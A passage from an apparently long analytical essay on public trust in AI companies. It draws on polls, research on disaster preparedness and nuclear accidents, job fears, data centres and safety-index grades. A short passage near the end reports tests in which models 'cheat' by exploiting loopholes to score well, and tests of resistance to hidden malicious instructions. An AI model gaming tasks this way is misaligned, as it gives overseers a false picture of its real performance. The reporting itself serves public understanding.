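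When the issue was morally important to people, the decision affected how much they trusted the officials and how fair they thought the procedure had been. The procedure itself had no effect. When the issue was morally unimportant, fair procedures moderately increased trust, and in the American survey the decision had no effect on it. The Swiss survey replicated the main findings. So if people know about both a company's values and its performance, values will affect their trust more on the issues they care about most, and performance may affect it on other issues.

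The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about AI companies. First, a fair procedure differs from a good safety record, and people might find an unfair hearing easier to ignore than an explosion. Second, moral importance was hard to isolate. The American survey compared two hazards that may have differed in other ways, and the Swiss one compared people who cared more about a single hazard with people who cared less. The finding is more believable because both designs gave similar results. Earle and Siegrist also point to a dispute among scholars of gun violence, in which supporters and opponents of gun ownership were not convinced by each other's data. If evidence can't settle a dispute among scholars, a company's safety report is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the company shouldn't exist.

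Competence may do little to build trust in a company that people think is dishonest. *When Does Competence Matter* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that whether competence builds trust depends on how people see the other party's character. The results also suggest that assurance from the situation can substitute for good character. A law with serious penalties might provide that assurance, letting people rely on a company without believing that it means well.

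This makes it harder to separate safety performance from elite cues. If trust depends on shared values, a politician can change opinion of a company by telling supporters that its leaders are or aren't like them, without mentioning its safeguards. It isn't clear how often this happens. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the research and concluded that the importance of trust varies between hazards and groups of people. He also warned that most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about causes. For example, approving of a technology may lead people to say they trust the companies behind it.

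### Prevention that nobody sees

The main difficulty for the performance view is that when a safeguard works, the public has nothing to notice. Healy and Malhotra studied this problem in government by comparing federal spending on disaster relief, mostly payments to victims, with spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. They combined data on both kinds of spending with disaster damage and presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. They then looked at changes within each county over time, adjusting for national swings.

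Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. Doubling it raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point on average, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. With each of the five elections left out in turn, the estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative four times and almost exactly zero once, and it never differed reliably from zero.

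Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. They found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles reduced later damage by about 0.1%. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, while the government spent $195 million a year on preparedness. A permanent 1% increase in that spending would therefore have cost about $2 million a year and prevented about $17 million of damage a year. This rough calculation gives a return of almost $9 per dollar, which is between the two published estimates.

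The estimate could be too high if counties tended to receive preparedness money after a few unusually bad years, since the following years would probably have been better anyway. Accounting for earlier damage and relief reduced the estimated effect from 0.134% to 0.106%.

Over the same period, the government spent nearly 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election, while preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants, fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Politicians seem to have funded what voters rewarded, although Healy and Malhotra attribute the last fall in preparedness spending to the government's new focus on terrorism.

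Most of the reasons Healy and Malhotra give for voters' indifference would also apply to an AI company that held back a finished model for three months because tests showed it could help amateurs break into hospital networks. The benefit would be spread across hospitals and patients everywhere, few of them the company's customers. Attacks that never happen don't make the news, and some of the prevented attacks would have come years later, when the company had a different chief executive. Nobody could observe what would have happened if the company had released the model on time. The drawbacks would be much easier to see, because subscribers would have to wait and a rival might get ahead.

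The delay may also have been unnecessary. The public can't tell whether the company prevented harm or raised a false alarm, because in either case nobody attacks a hospital with the model. People could find out only if a rival released a similar model without waiting. The first company would look wise if attacks followed and timid if they didn't, so it may get no credit for its caution until a careless rival's model causes harm.

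When a company says it delayed a model because the model was dangerous, people who can't check have good reason to doubt both the danger and the motive. The model might not work properly, or the company might be calling it dangerous to advertise how powerful it is. People who withhold credit for the delay are therefore not necessarily short-sighted.

The findings on disasters may not fully apply to companies. Many voters receive relief as a cheque, so they may be rewarding the money more than the government's handling of the disaster. The public may also care about prevention more than election results suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research published by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in 2022, argues that legislators underestimate support for preparedness. People can want prevention and still not reward those who provide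 it, because they don't know who was responsible or whether it worked. If so, an AI company would need better evidence of what its safeguards prevented to get credit for prevention.

### What nuclear accidents did to public opinion

Nuclear power provides the longest record of how accidents affect public opinion of a feared technology. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap traced American polls in *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994). In the mid-1970s, more Americans favoured building new reactors than opposed it. Support fell sharply after the accident at Three Mile Island, recovered a little, and then declined again until opponents became the majority in the early 1980s. Opposition rose further after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986.

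The accidents contributed to the decline in support for nuclear power, but they don't explain all of it. Opposition kept growing in the early 1980s, when no American reactor had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. Reactors had become much more expensive, power companies were cancelling plants they had already begun to build, and campaigners had made safety a subject of constant dispute. Three Mile Island may have had a lasting effect partly because it changed how people understood later news.

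When some of the fuel melted in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in October 1966, the press paid little attention, as William Gamson and Andre Modigliani point out in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). Journalists and politicians then presented nuclear power almost entirely as progress, and no national movement opposed it. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, such a movement existed, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier. Three Mile Island was also more newsworthy, because it involved days of uncertainty and official advice that pregnant women and young children living nearby should leave. Even so, a partial meltdown near a major city had almost no effect on national opinion when hardly anyone in public life treated it as a warning.

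Chernobyl was a far worse accident, and the risk specialist Harry Otway predicted that it would "change forever the relationship between laypeople and experts." McDaniels (1988) quotes him and compares two small surveys, one from just before the accident and the other from late May 1986. Attitudes to nuclear power had changed in the expected direction. Eiser and White describe a stronger test, because Eiser and two colleagues surveyed the same people shortly before Chernobyl and again afterwards. These people lived about 16 km from a nuclear plant. Their opposition to that plant and to new ones had grown only modestly, and their views before the accident were the best predictor of their views after it. Western supporters of nuclear power could also reply that Soviet reactors had a different and less safe design.

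In March 2011, a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. People around the world heard about the same accident, but opinion of nuclear power changed much more in some countries than in others. Kim and co-authors (2013) and Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017) therefore looked for explanations in national circumstances as well as in the accident itself. Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon (2013) compared surveys from before and after the accident in Britain and Japan. The Japanese lost trust in nuclear safety and regulation and became less willing to accept nuclear power, while British attitudes changed little.

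Distance explains some of this, because the families who had to leave their homes were Japanese. But it can't explain why the accident had such different political consequences in Britain and Germany, which are about equally far from Fukushima. In Britain, the Conservative and Labour parties continued to support new reactors, and the chief nuclear inspector found no reason to close existing ones. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors only months before the accident, but suspended the oldest within days of it. That summer, the German parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by 2022.

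German leaders thus signaled to their voters much more strongly than British leaders did that the accident mattered at home. But many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, and the accident happened two weeks before an important state election. Merkel may have been anticipating her voters' reaction, as Kennedy did over Vietnam. National politics and media seem to have strongly influenced how far opinion moved and how long the change lasted. But opinion usually turned against nuclear power soon after a widely reported accident, so politics and media were not the only cause.

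Nearly all these surveys were about nuclear power as a technology, and very few were about particular companies. They show that an accident can damage a whole industry, but not whether a power company with a good safety record keeps more of the public's trust than one with a bad record.

### When safety performance should count

Safety performance should influence opinion most when people can see it, know which company is responsible, identify with those harmed, and hear similar accounts of what happened from rival elites.

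Visibility depends heavily on the media. Healy and Malhotra cite research in which voters punished school board members for falling test scores only when news coverage had made education a prominent issue. They also cite evidence that politicians in India responded more actively to crises in places with a stronger media presence.

If people can't tell which company is to blame for an accident, careful companies suffer too. After Three Mile Island, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at any of them could ruin the rest. People can distinguish between plants when they have the information. Of the negative statements in Slovic's experiment, one about an accident at a plant in another state was among the least damaging to trust. Responsibility may be harder to establish with AI, since many products run on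 another company's model and customers may know only the name on the app.

There is less evidence about victims. David Karol and Edward Miguel found that in 2004 George W. Bush lost more votes in states that had suffered more casualties in Iraq. Voters may have felt those losses more because the soldiers came from their own state, but local newspapers and television also reported them more fully, so visibility could explain some of the effect. Similarly, people might judge an AI company more harshly for an attack that closed their local hospital than for one on a foreign firm's servers.

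Disagreement among elites can itself make a danger seem greater. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about a public agency dealing with a local hazard. In two of their three experiments, readers thought the risk was greater when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the risk information was the same.

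Disagreement between parties also affects whom people blame. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked Americans which officials were most at fault. People who learned the officials' parties tended to blame those from the other side, but learning each official's job made their judgements less partisan. If the public knew which safety duties an AI company had accepted and which it had neglected, its political allies might find the company harder to excuse.

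## The view that jobs, daily experience and older distrust matter more than either

The first two views both assume that people care a good deal about how AI companies handle serious danger, but disagree about how people judge it. The third view holds that this danger has little to do with most people's opinions. If it is right, a wave of layoffs should change opinion more than a failed safety test or a senator's speech.

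### Fear for jobs

In late 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026), showing them a list of 20 possible harms from AI. Job loss worried the most people (64%), followed by becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all worried more people than AI "going rogue". Anthropic counted everyone who chose anything above the bottom of a five-point scale as worried, so these figures measure how widespread each worry is, but not how strong.

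In September 2026, CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults for *Will AI harm humans?* and found that those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. Age and party made little difference. But dislike of AI may come first, since people who already dislike it will probably expect the worst about jobs. Most respondents also worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, so fear for jobs had not replaced this more serious fear.

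Party matters more on some questions. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. When those who were somewhat concerned are included, the figures were closer, at 89% and 78%, so the two groups differed mainly in how strongly they felt.

Most workers who expect AI to reduce job opportunities aren't concerned about their own jobs. In the same survey, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. More than 70% of workers expected this, but only 30% were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, so at least four in ten expected fewer opportunities without that concern. They may have seen colleagues or relatives lose work, but many probably got the idea from the news or from public figures.

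### Using AI more and liking it less

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in Quinnipiac's surveys. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the new pessimism therefore seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion.

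Disappointment with chatbots is unlikely to explain why people soured on AI. It should have reduced trust in AI's information, but the share of Americans who trusted that information most or almost all of the time barely changed during the year, staying at about a fifth.

Heavy AI users are less worried about job losses. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day feared them, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Using AI may reassure people, or less worried people may be more willing to use it. Quinnipiac's poll is too small to test the first explanation reliably. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 49% of white-collar workers and 18% of blue-collar workers used AI at work, yet almost equal shares (71% and 73%) expected fewer jobs. Even if using AI reduced fear by the full 16 points in Anthropic's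 data, that 31-point difference in use would produce a difference in fear of only about 5 points, which a sample of 800 workers can't reliably detect.

People fear some harms from AI that they haven't experienced themselves. About a fifth of people worried about becoming dependent on AI told Anthropic that losing access to it tomorrow would seriously disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of people without that worry.

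Young adults have changed their views most. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of all adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, about the same as in 2023. Among people aged 18 to 29, it fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share of this group with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in the last year.

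Jobs could explain part of this, since the share of young adults expecting AI to reduce employment rose by 13 points in the same year, to 75%. But 84% of people aged 45 to 59 expected the same, and they had not turned against AI as sharply. Pollsters also disagree about whether young adults are unusually worried about jobs. Quinnipiac found them the most pessimistic generation, while in May CBS News (2026) found them somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. YouGov (2026) found that young adults worried more than older people about losing jobs they depend on, but were also more hopeful that everyone would share in the economic gains.

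Young people's discontent may be more about the economic system than about AI. In a summer survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, reported in Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 47% viewed capitalism positively or neutrally, and 68% viewed socialism that way. People who think the economic system is rigged already have a reason to distrust the companies now gaining most from it.

### Data centres

Many Americans will encounter the AI industry through data centres built near their homes. In a March Quinnipiac poll, Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. Among opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll offered only those three reasons, so opponents could not cite concerns about what the data centre would be used for.

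*America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a survey of 1,566 registered voters published by the consultancy Veleonis and the pollster co/efficient, suggests that environmental impacts only partly explain opposition to data centres. Half of the voters named electricity, water or other environmental impacts, but a third would oppose a nearby data centre whatever the details, so a promise to pay for the extra power would not win them over.

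Higher electricity bills can worry people more than job losses do. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss. How people rank their fears evidently depends on which ones a pollster lists.

The complaint that data centres raise bills fits the third view well, because people feel the cost without anyone having to explain a safety test to them. But someone still has to tell them that a data centre raised their bill, and that person may be a politician. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that by October data centres had become prominent in major midterm races.

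### Distrust older than ChatGPT

Only 15% of the people in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest of any institution listed, below the federal government (20%) and far below independent experts (43%). Although Anthropic has an interest in the subject, it has no obvious reason to publish an unflattering number about its own industry unless the number is true.

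Some of this distrust may be older than the companies' fame. O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They measured four cultural values, meaning broad outlooks that people bring to many issues:

- individualism, the belief that people should look after themselves without interference from society
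- egalitarianism, support for greater equality between groups
- general aversion to risk
- techno-scepticism, which they measured with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable"

The researchers then built a statistical model to predict opinions of AI from these values and from characteristics such as age, income and political orientation. To find out how much the values mattered, they compared this model with one without the values' direct effects on opinion. The table gives the share of variation in people's answers that each model explained.

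| Opinion | Without the values | With the values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| AI will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| I support the use of AI | 46% | 47% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 9% | 24% |
| The government should regulate AI | 8% | 20% |

Adding values to the model at least doubled the share of variation it explained for every opinion except support for using AI. The model already used the benefits people expected to predict that support, and values affect it partly by changing those expectations. Unsurprisingly, techno-sceptics were less supportive of AI. Egalitarians and risk-averse people were more supportive, the reverse of the usual pattern for new technologies.

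The study shows that people's general outlook was related to their opinion of AI before most of them had any experience of chatbots or had heard executives warn about extinction. It doesn't show that the outlook caused the opinion. The researchers assumed that values influence opinions of AI and not the reverse, and they acknowledge that models with different assumptions could fit the data equally well. Techno-scepticism also overlaps with the opinion of AI it is supposed to explain, since a person who agrees that "I am worried about where all this technology is leading" may be thinking of AI. Values that change slowly can explain why some people are warier than others, but not why young adults' opinions worsened so much in two years.

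Distrust of AI companies also seems to go beyond distrust of technology firms in general, although the two polls compared here asked different questions. In early 2026, 47% of American citizens trusted technology companies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly and 46% did not, according to YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026). In a June Pew poll, about six in ten respondents had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as Diario TI's *Dario Amodei admite que la industria de la IA aún no cumple* reports.

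### Extinction warnings and nearer harms

The most explicit case that catastrophic risk has little influence on public opinion comes from people who want the public to take that risk seriously. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that years of prominent warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead.

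Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. Their two co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They are therefore defending a strategy as well as reporting research. They hope that anger about more immediate harms will lead to rules, such as compulsory safety testing, that also guard against catastrophe.

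An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Respondents repeatedly saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

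This method ranks messages against each other without showing whether any of them moves people to act, and even the message that comes last could persuade many people. The winning theme also doesn't lead easily to political action. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Extinction warnings may be poor at mobilising people, but the fear behind them is about as common as the fear for jobs. The researchers cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, while 57% in their own five-country survey were concerned about jobs. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

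Americans were paying more attention to AI's dangers by autumn 2026. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 69% had followed the news that major companies were calling for a slowdown. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The poll doesn't show which goal respondents would put first, because they could call every goal important, but concern about jobs clearly had not replaced concern about danger.

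### Executives' forecasts and social media's record

Defenders of cue theory can reply that people learned to fear for their jobs from AI executives. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that an industry does more damage by voicing a fear about itself than by saying nothing. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker similarly blamed Amodei's warnings for feeding a backlash, especially against data centres. Amodei, who like Baker has money at stake in the dispute, replied that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026).

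Before 2025, 75% of Americans had already told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, so Amodei's forecast can't have created that belief. The forecast may have contributed to the rise from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, or to the larger rise in Quinnipiac's surveys. Earlier predictions of automation by economists and other executives could also have acted as cues, long before pollsters began asking about AI.

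Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have since softened their forecasts as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public, according to the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos in *Dario Amodei Akui Dunia Dilanda Krisis Kepercayaan AI, Industri Dituntut Buktikan Manfaatnya* (2026). If executives' statements sustain the fear of job losses, it should now level off or fall, unless employers cut enough jobs to keep people afraid. If the fear persists, that would be weaker evidence against cue theory, because people may remember the original warning and never hear the softer forecasts.

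Supporters of the performance view can also reply that older distrust may be a fair judgment of how technology firms have behaved. Common Dreams (2026) quotes the journalist Russell Brandom, who argues that people's experience of social media has turned them against the industry's plans for AI. He cites a survey in which 64% of Americans thought social media had harmed democracy. Many of the people Trippenbach and colleagues interviewed or surveyed also named social media companies and their leaders as a problem. On this account, people do judge AI companies on performance, but partly on the past performance of social media companies such as Facebook.

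Existing polls can't show whether people distrust AI companies because of social media's record or because they distrust powerful institutions in general, since both groups give the same answer. General suspicion doesn't fit well with the Veleonis survey, in which voters liked Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft but not Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. Social media can't be the whole explanation either, since Anthropic has never run a social network. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have asked people about social media firms and other institutions before those same people had an opinion of AI companies, then checked which earlier view better predicted that opinion.

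## What the public knows of safety records, and whether better records bring better reputations

A good safety record can help a company's reputation only if people have heard of the company and know something about how it behaves. Many Americans haven't heard of some leading AI companies. In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they recognised. Almost all recognised Google (96%) and most recognised OpenAI (74%), but only 47% recognised Anthropic, even though its dispute with the Pentagon was making headlines that spring, and 15% recognised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Fewer than 2% claimed to recognise a fictional company on the list, so most respondents were probably not guessing.

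People often know a product without knowing who makes it. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, found that 51% had heard of xAI's chatbot Grok and 51% had heard of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, though few had used Claude recently. When asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

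### No company has a name for responsible AI

In May 2026, the pollster co/efficient asked voters which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. According to Veleonis, which released the survey with co/efficient, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google came first with 10%. The same voters found it easier to name a leader in other fields, with 54% choosing Google for online search and 34% choosing Apple for phone privacy.

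The 59% includes people who don't know enough to choose and people who think every company is careless. A well-informed voter could reasonably choose "none", since experts who grade the companies' safety practices rate none of them highly.

The voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by an average of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI unfavourably, by 20 to 42 points. All eight companies' executives had negative ratings, from −3 for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to −66 for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was at −33 and OpenAI's Sam Altman at −51.

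Amodei's advantage over Altman almost disappears among young adults. In a CNBC poll of about 1,000 people aged 18 to 34, 69% did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI, according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026). Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds said the same of Amodei, so he was at most a couple of points ahead. Warning about AI doesn't guarantee trust either. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), many respondents accepted Musk's warnings about AI's dangers, but a majority didn't trust him to manage them.

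Other polls measure trust in company leaders as a group. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll from 13 November, covered the leaders of "major AI companies". In the same month, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) found that 33% of Americans had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest figure for any group Pew asked about. Only 4% had a great deal of confidence, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026). These questions can't show whether people think better of careful companies than of careless ones.

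### Anthropic's high place in the Axios Harris ranking

Axios reported that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the May 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations. Anthropic's caution may explain its higher place, though the way Harris compiles the ranking makes this uncertain.

Axios (2026) explains the method. In December 2025, 6,226 Americans each named the two companies they thought had the best reputations and the two they thought had the worst. Harris listed the 100 companies with the most mentions. In February and March 2026, a second sample of 18,523 people said which of these companies they knew, and each rated three they were very or somewhat familiar with. Harris calculated each company's score from about 325 people's ratings on seven dimensions of reputation, including trust, character, business trajectory and, since 2026, relevance to people's lives.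 Safety isn't a separate dimension, so people could rate Anthropic highly because Claude is useful or because the business is growing.

The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) groups Anthropic with Toyota, Honda and Samsung as companies that offer "durable, reliable relationships". It doesn't mention safety tests. That description is the pollster's interpretation, and the ranking doesn't test it.

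Republicans and Democrats gave Anthropic scores one point apart. Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, compared with one point higher in 2024, a sign of party sorting. These gaps are based on small groups. Assuming that about 120 of a company's raters support each party and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error on a gap is about five points. On those assumptions, OpenAI's gap is clearly real, but Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction.

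### Who rates the company

Anthropic was rated well in Harris's late-winter poll and badly in co/efficient's May poll. Much of the difference probably comes from who rated it. Harris used ratings only from people who said they knew the company, while Veleonis describes no such filter for the co/efficient poll, so voters who had never heard of Anthropic could presumably rate it. People who know Anthropic also differ from the general public. In the survey by Alvarez and colleagues, awareness of the company was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less.

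A rough calculation shows how much of Anthropic's rating the filter could explain. Suppose the 47% of voters who had heard of Anthropic viewed it favourably by 20 points. For its overall rating to be −20, the other 53% would have to view it unfavourably by about 55 points. That is plausible if they judged it as just another AI company, because few Americans trust the leaders of such companies. But −20 is the mildest rating in the range Veleonis gives for the four unpopular companies. If Anthropic's rating was closer to −42, almost everyone who hadn't heard of it would have to dislike it, and the filter could not fully explain the rating.

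An earlier poll also suggests that the filter isn't the whole explanation. Blue Rose Research surveyed 4,655 people in December 2025, and the campaign group Climate Power (2026) published the results. Respondents could say that they hadn't heard enough about a company to judge it. For Anthropic, 79% chose this answer, 8% were favourable and 13% were unfavourable. People with an opinion therefore leaned against the company even when others could decline to give one.

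The two results also measure different things. Harris compares each company with 99 others, some of which are on the list because people named them as having the worst reputations, so a company can rank well without being popular.

### Safety grades beside public ratings

If good safety records improve reputations, the public should tend to rate companies with better records more highly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares companies' records in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence covering 37 indicators, including dangerous-capability tests, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, though the reviewers criticised its military work. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta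 had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally as they approached dangerous thresholds.

The polling firm Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust AI brands to do the right thing, and records how many have no opinion. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents Morning Consult's results from March and April, which the table compares with the Index and Blue Rose's poll. Net trust is the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it. Morning Consult asked about Google's Gemini and Meta AI, while Blue Rose asked about Google and Facebook.

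| Company | Safety grade (score) | No opinion, Morning Consult | Net trust, all adults | Trust it, among those with an opinion | Net favourability, Blue Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 73% | +8 | 65% | −5 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 44% | +9 | 58% | −7 |
| Google | C (2.01) | 47% | +23 | 72% | +58 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 32% | +8 | 56% | +27 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 80% | −2 | 45% | −22 |
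| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 68% | 0 | 50% | – |

Some of the ratings follow the grades. Anthropic is above OpenAI in the Axios Harris ranking, and the ratings of Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg in the co/efficient survey are in the same order as their companies' grades. Google is the clearest exception, with a lower score than Anthropic or OpenAI but much better public ratings. Facebook's rating in the Blue Rose poll is also far better than Meta's D+ would suggest.

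A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's places in the two orderings. It is 1 if the orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For safety scores and trust among people with an opinion, Σd² is 8, so ρ is 0.77. Of the 720 ways to order six companies, 37 would agree with the safety scores at least this well, so agreement this close would arise by luck about 5% of the time.

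The agreement between the two rankings is suggestive, but most of it comes from xAI and DeepSeek, which are at the bottom of both. Americans may distrust DeepSeek because it is Chinese and xAI because of Musk, without knowing how either company tests its models. Without DeepSeek, the probability of such close agreement by chance rises to about 12%.

Familiarity could also explain the ratings. If we measure familiarity by the share of people with an opinion of a company, its rank correlation with trust among those people is 0.31, compared with 0.77 for safety scores. For net trust among all adults, the correlation is 0.71 for familiarity and 0.54 for safety scores. This second comparison is biased towards familiarity, since net trust must be close to zero when hardly anyone has an opinion. The first is also unreliable, because the few people with an opinion of Anthropic may be mostly its customers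 and admirers.

A better safety grade doesn't guarantee a better reputation, as these six companies show. The sample is too small to separate the effect of safety from the effects of fame, nationality, popular products and a controversial owner.

Changes over time test more directly whether a company benefits from improving. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Index, the grades of OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek fell. All three had lost net trust in the year to April 2026, by between 1.5 and 5.5 points. But Meta lost 5 points even though it was the only one of the six whose grade rose, and Gemini gained 6 although Google's grade stayed the same. The results for Meta and Google are hard to explain if the public rewards improvement, but the evidence is weak because the periods only partly overlap and the institute added two indicators to the July edition.

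A company's safety record also depends on what the tester measures. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the safety company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, exploiting loopholes to score well in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. People who judge companies on one of these tests could reach a different conclusion from people who rely on the Index, even though both groups are judging safety performance.

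The Future of Life Institute hopes that its grades will create "reputational pressure" on companies. That pressure could work through public opinion only if ordinary people heard about the grades. It could also come from journalists, investors and employees who read them, but polls of the public would not detect that.

### Products people already know

Google's popularity suggests that people judge AI companies partly by products they have used for years. Voters who trust Google for search may name it when asked about responsible AI because it is the company they know best.

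In Morning Consult's American data, net trust was 18 for ChatGPT but only 9 for OpenAI, which makes it. OpenAI's safety record is the same whichever name the pollster uses, so the difference must come from something else, probably people's experience of the product. Net trust in ChatGPT also varied from 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India to 3 in Canada. People in different countries may use rating scales differently, but OpenAI's safety record can't explain a gap that large unless people in each country hear very different accounts of it.

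But use alone doesn't make a company popular. Verasight found that about as many Americans had used Gemini (46%) as ChatGPT (45%) in the past 30 days, yet they trusted Gemini more. Google has had decades to build goodwill through search, maps and email. Facebook is also familiar, but Meta rated poorly in the co/efficient survey, which suggests that familiarity can hurt a company if people dislike what they know about it.

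Amodei doesn't seem to expect safety alone to win people over. Common Dreams reports that in August 2026 he doubted that a publicity campaign could change the public's view of AI, and said that one of the few things that could build trust was "actually curing cancer". Curing cancer would be a benefit of AI, not a way of preventing its harms.

People may trust an AI company because of its safety record or because they use its products. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same people which AI products they use, what they know about each company's safety record, and how much they trust each company. If people who know the records trust careful companies more, even when they don't use their products, safety performance is the more likely reason. Product use is the more likely reason if Claude users trust Anthropic without knowing anything about its tests.

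### Whether developers put safety over profits

Many Americans have a view about AI companies' priorities, even if they know little about individual companies. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Respondents said whether they trusted the creators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to "put safety over profits". The researchers scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The average was 3.19 and the standard deviation 2.40, which together imply that about 49% said no, 29% weren't sure and 22% said yes.

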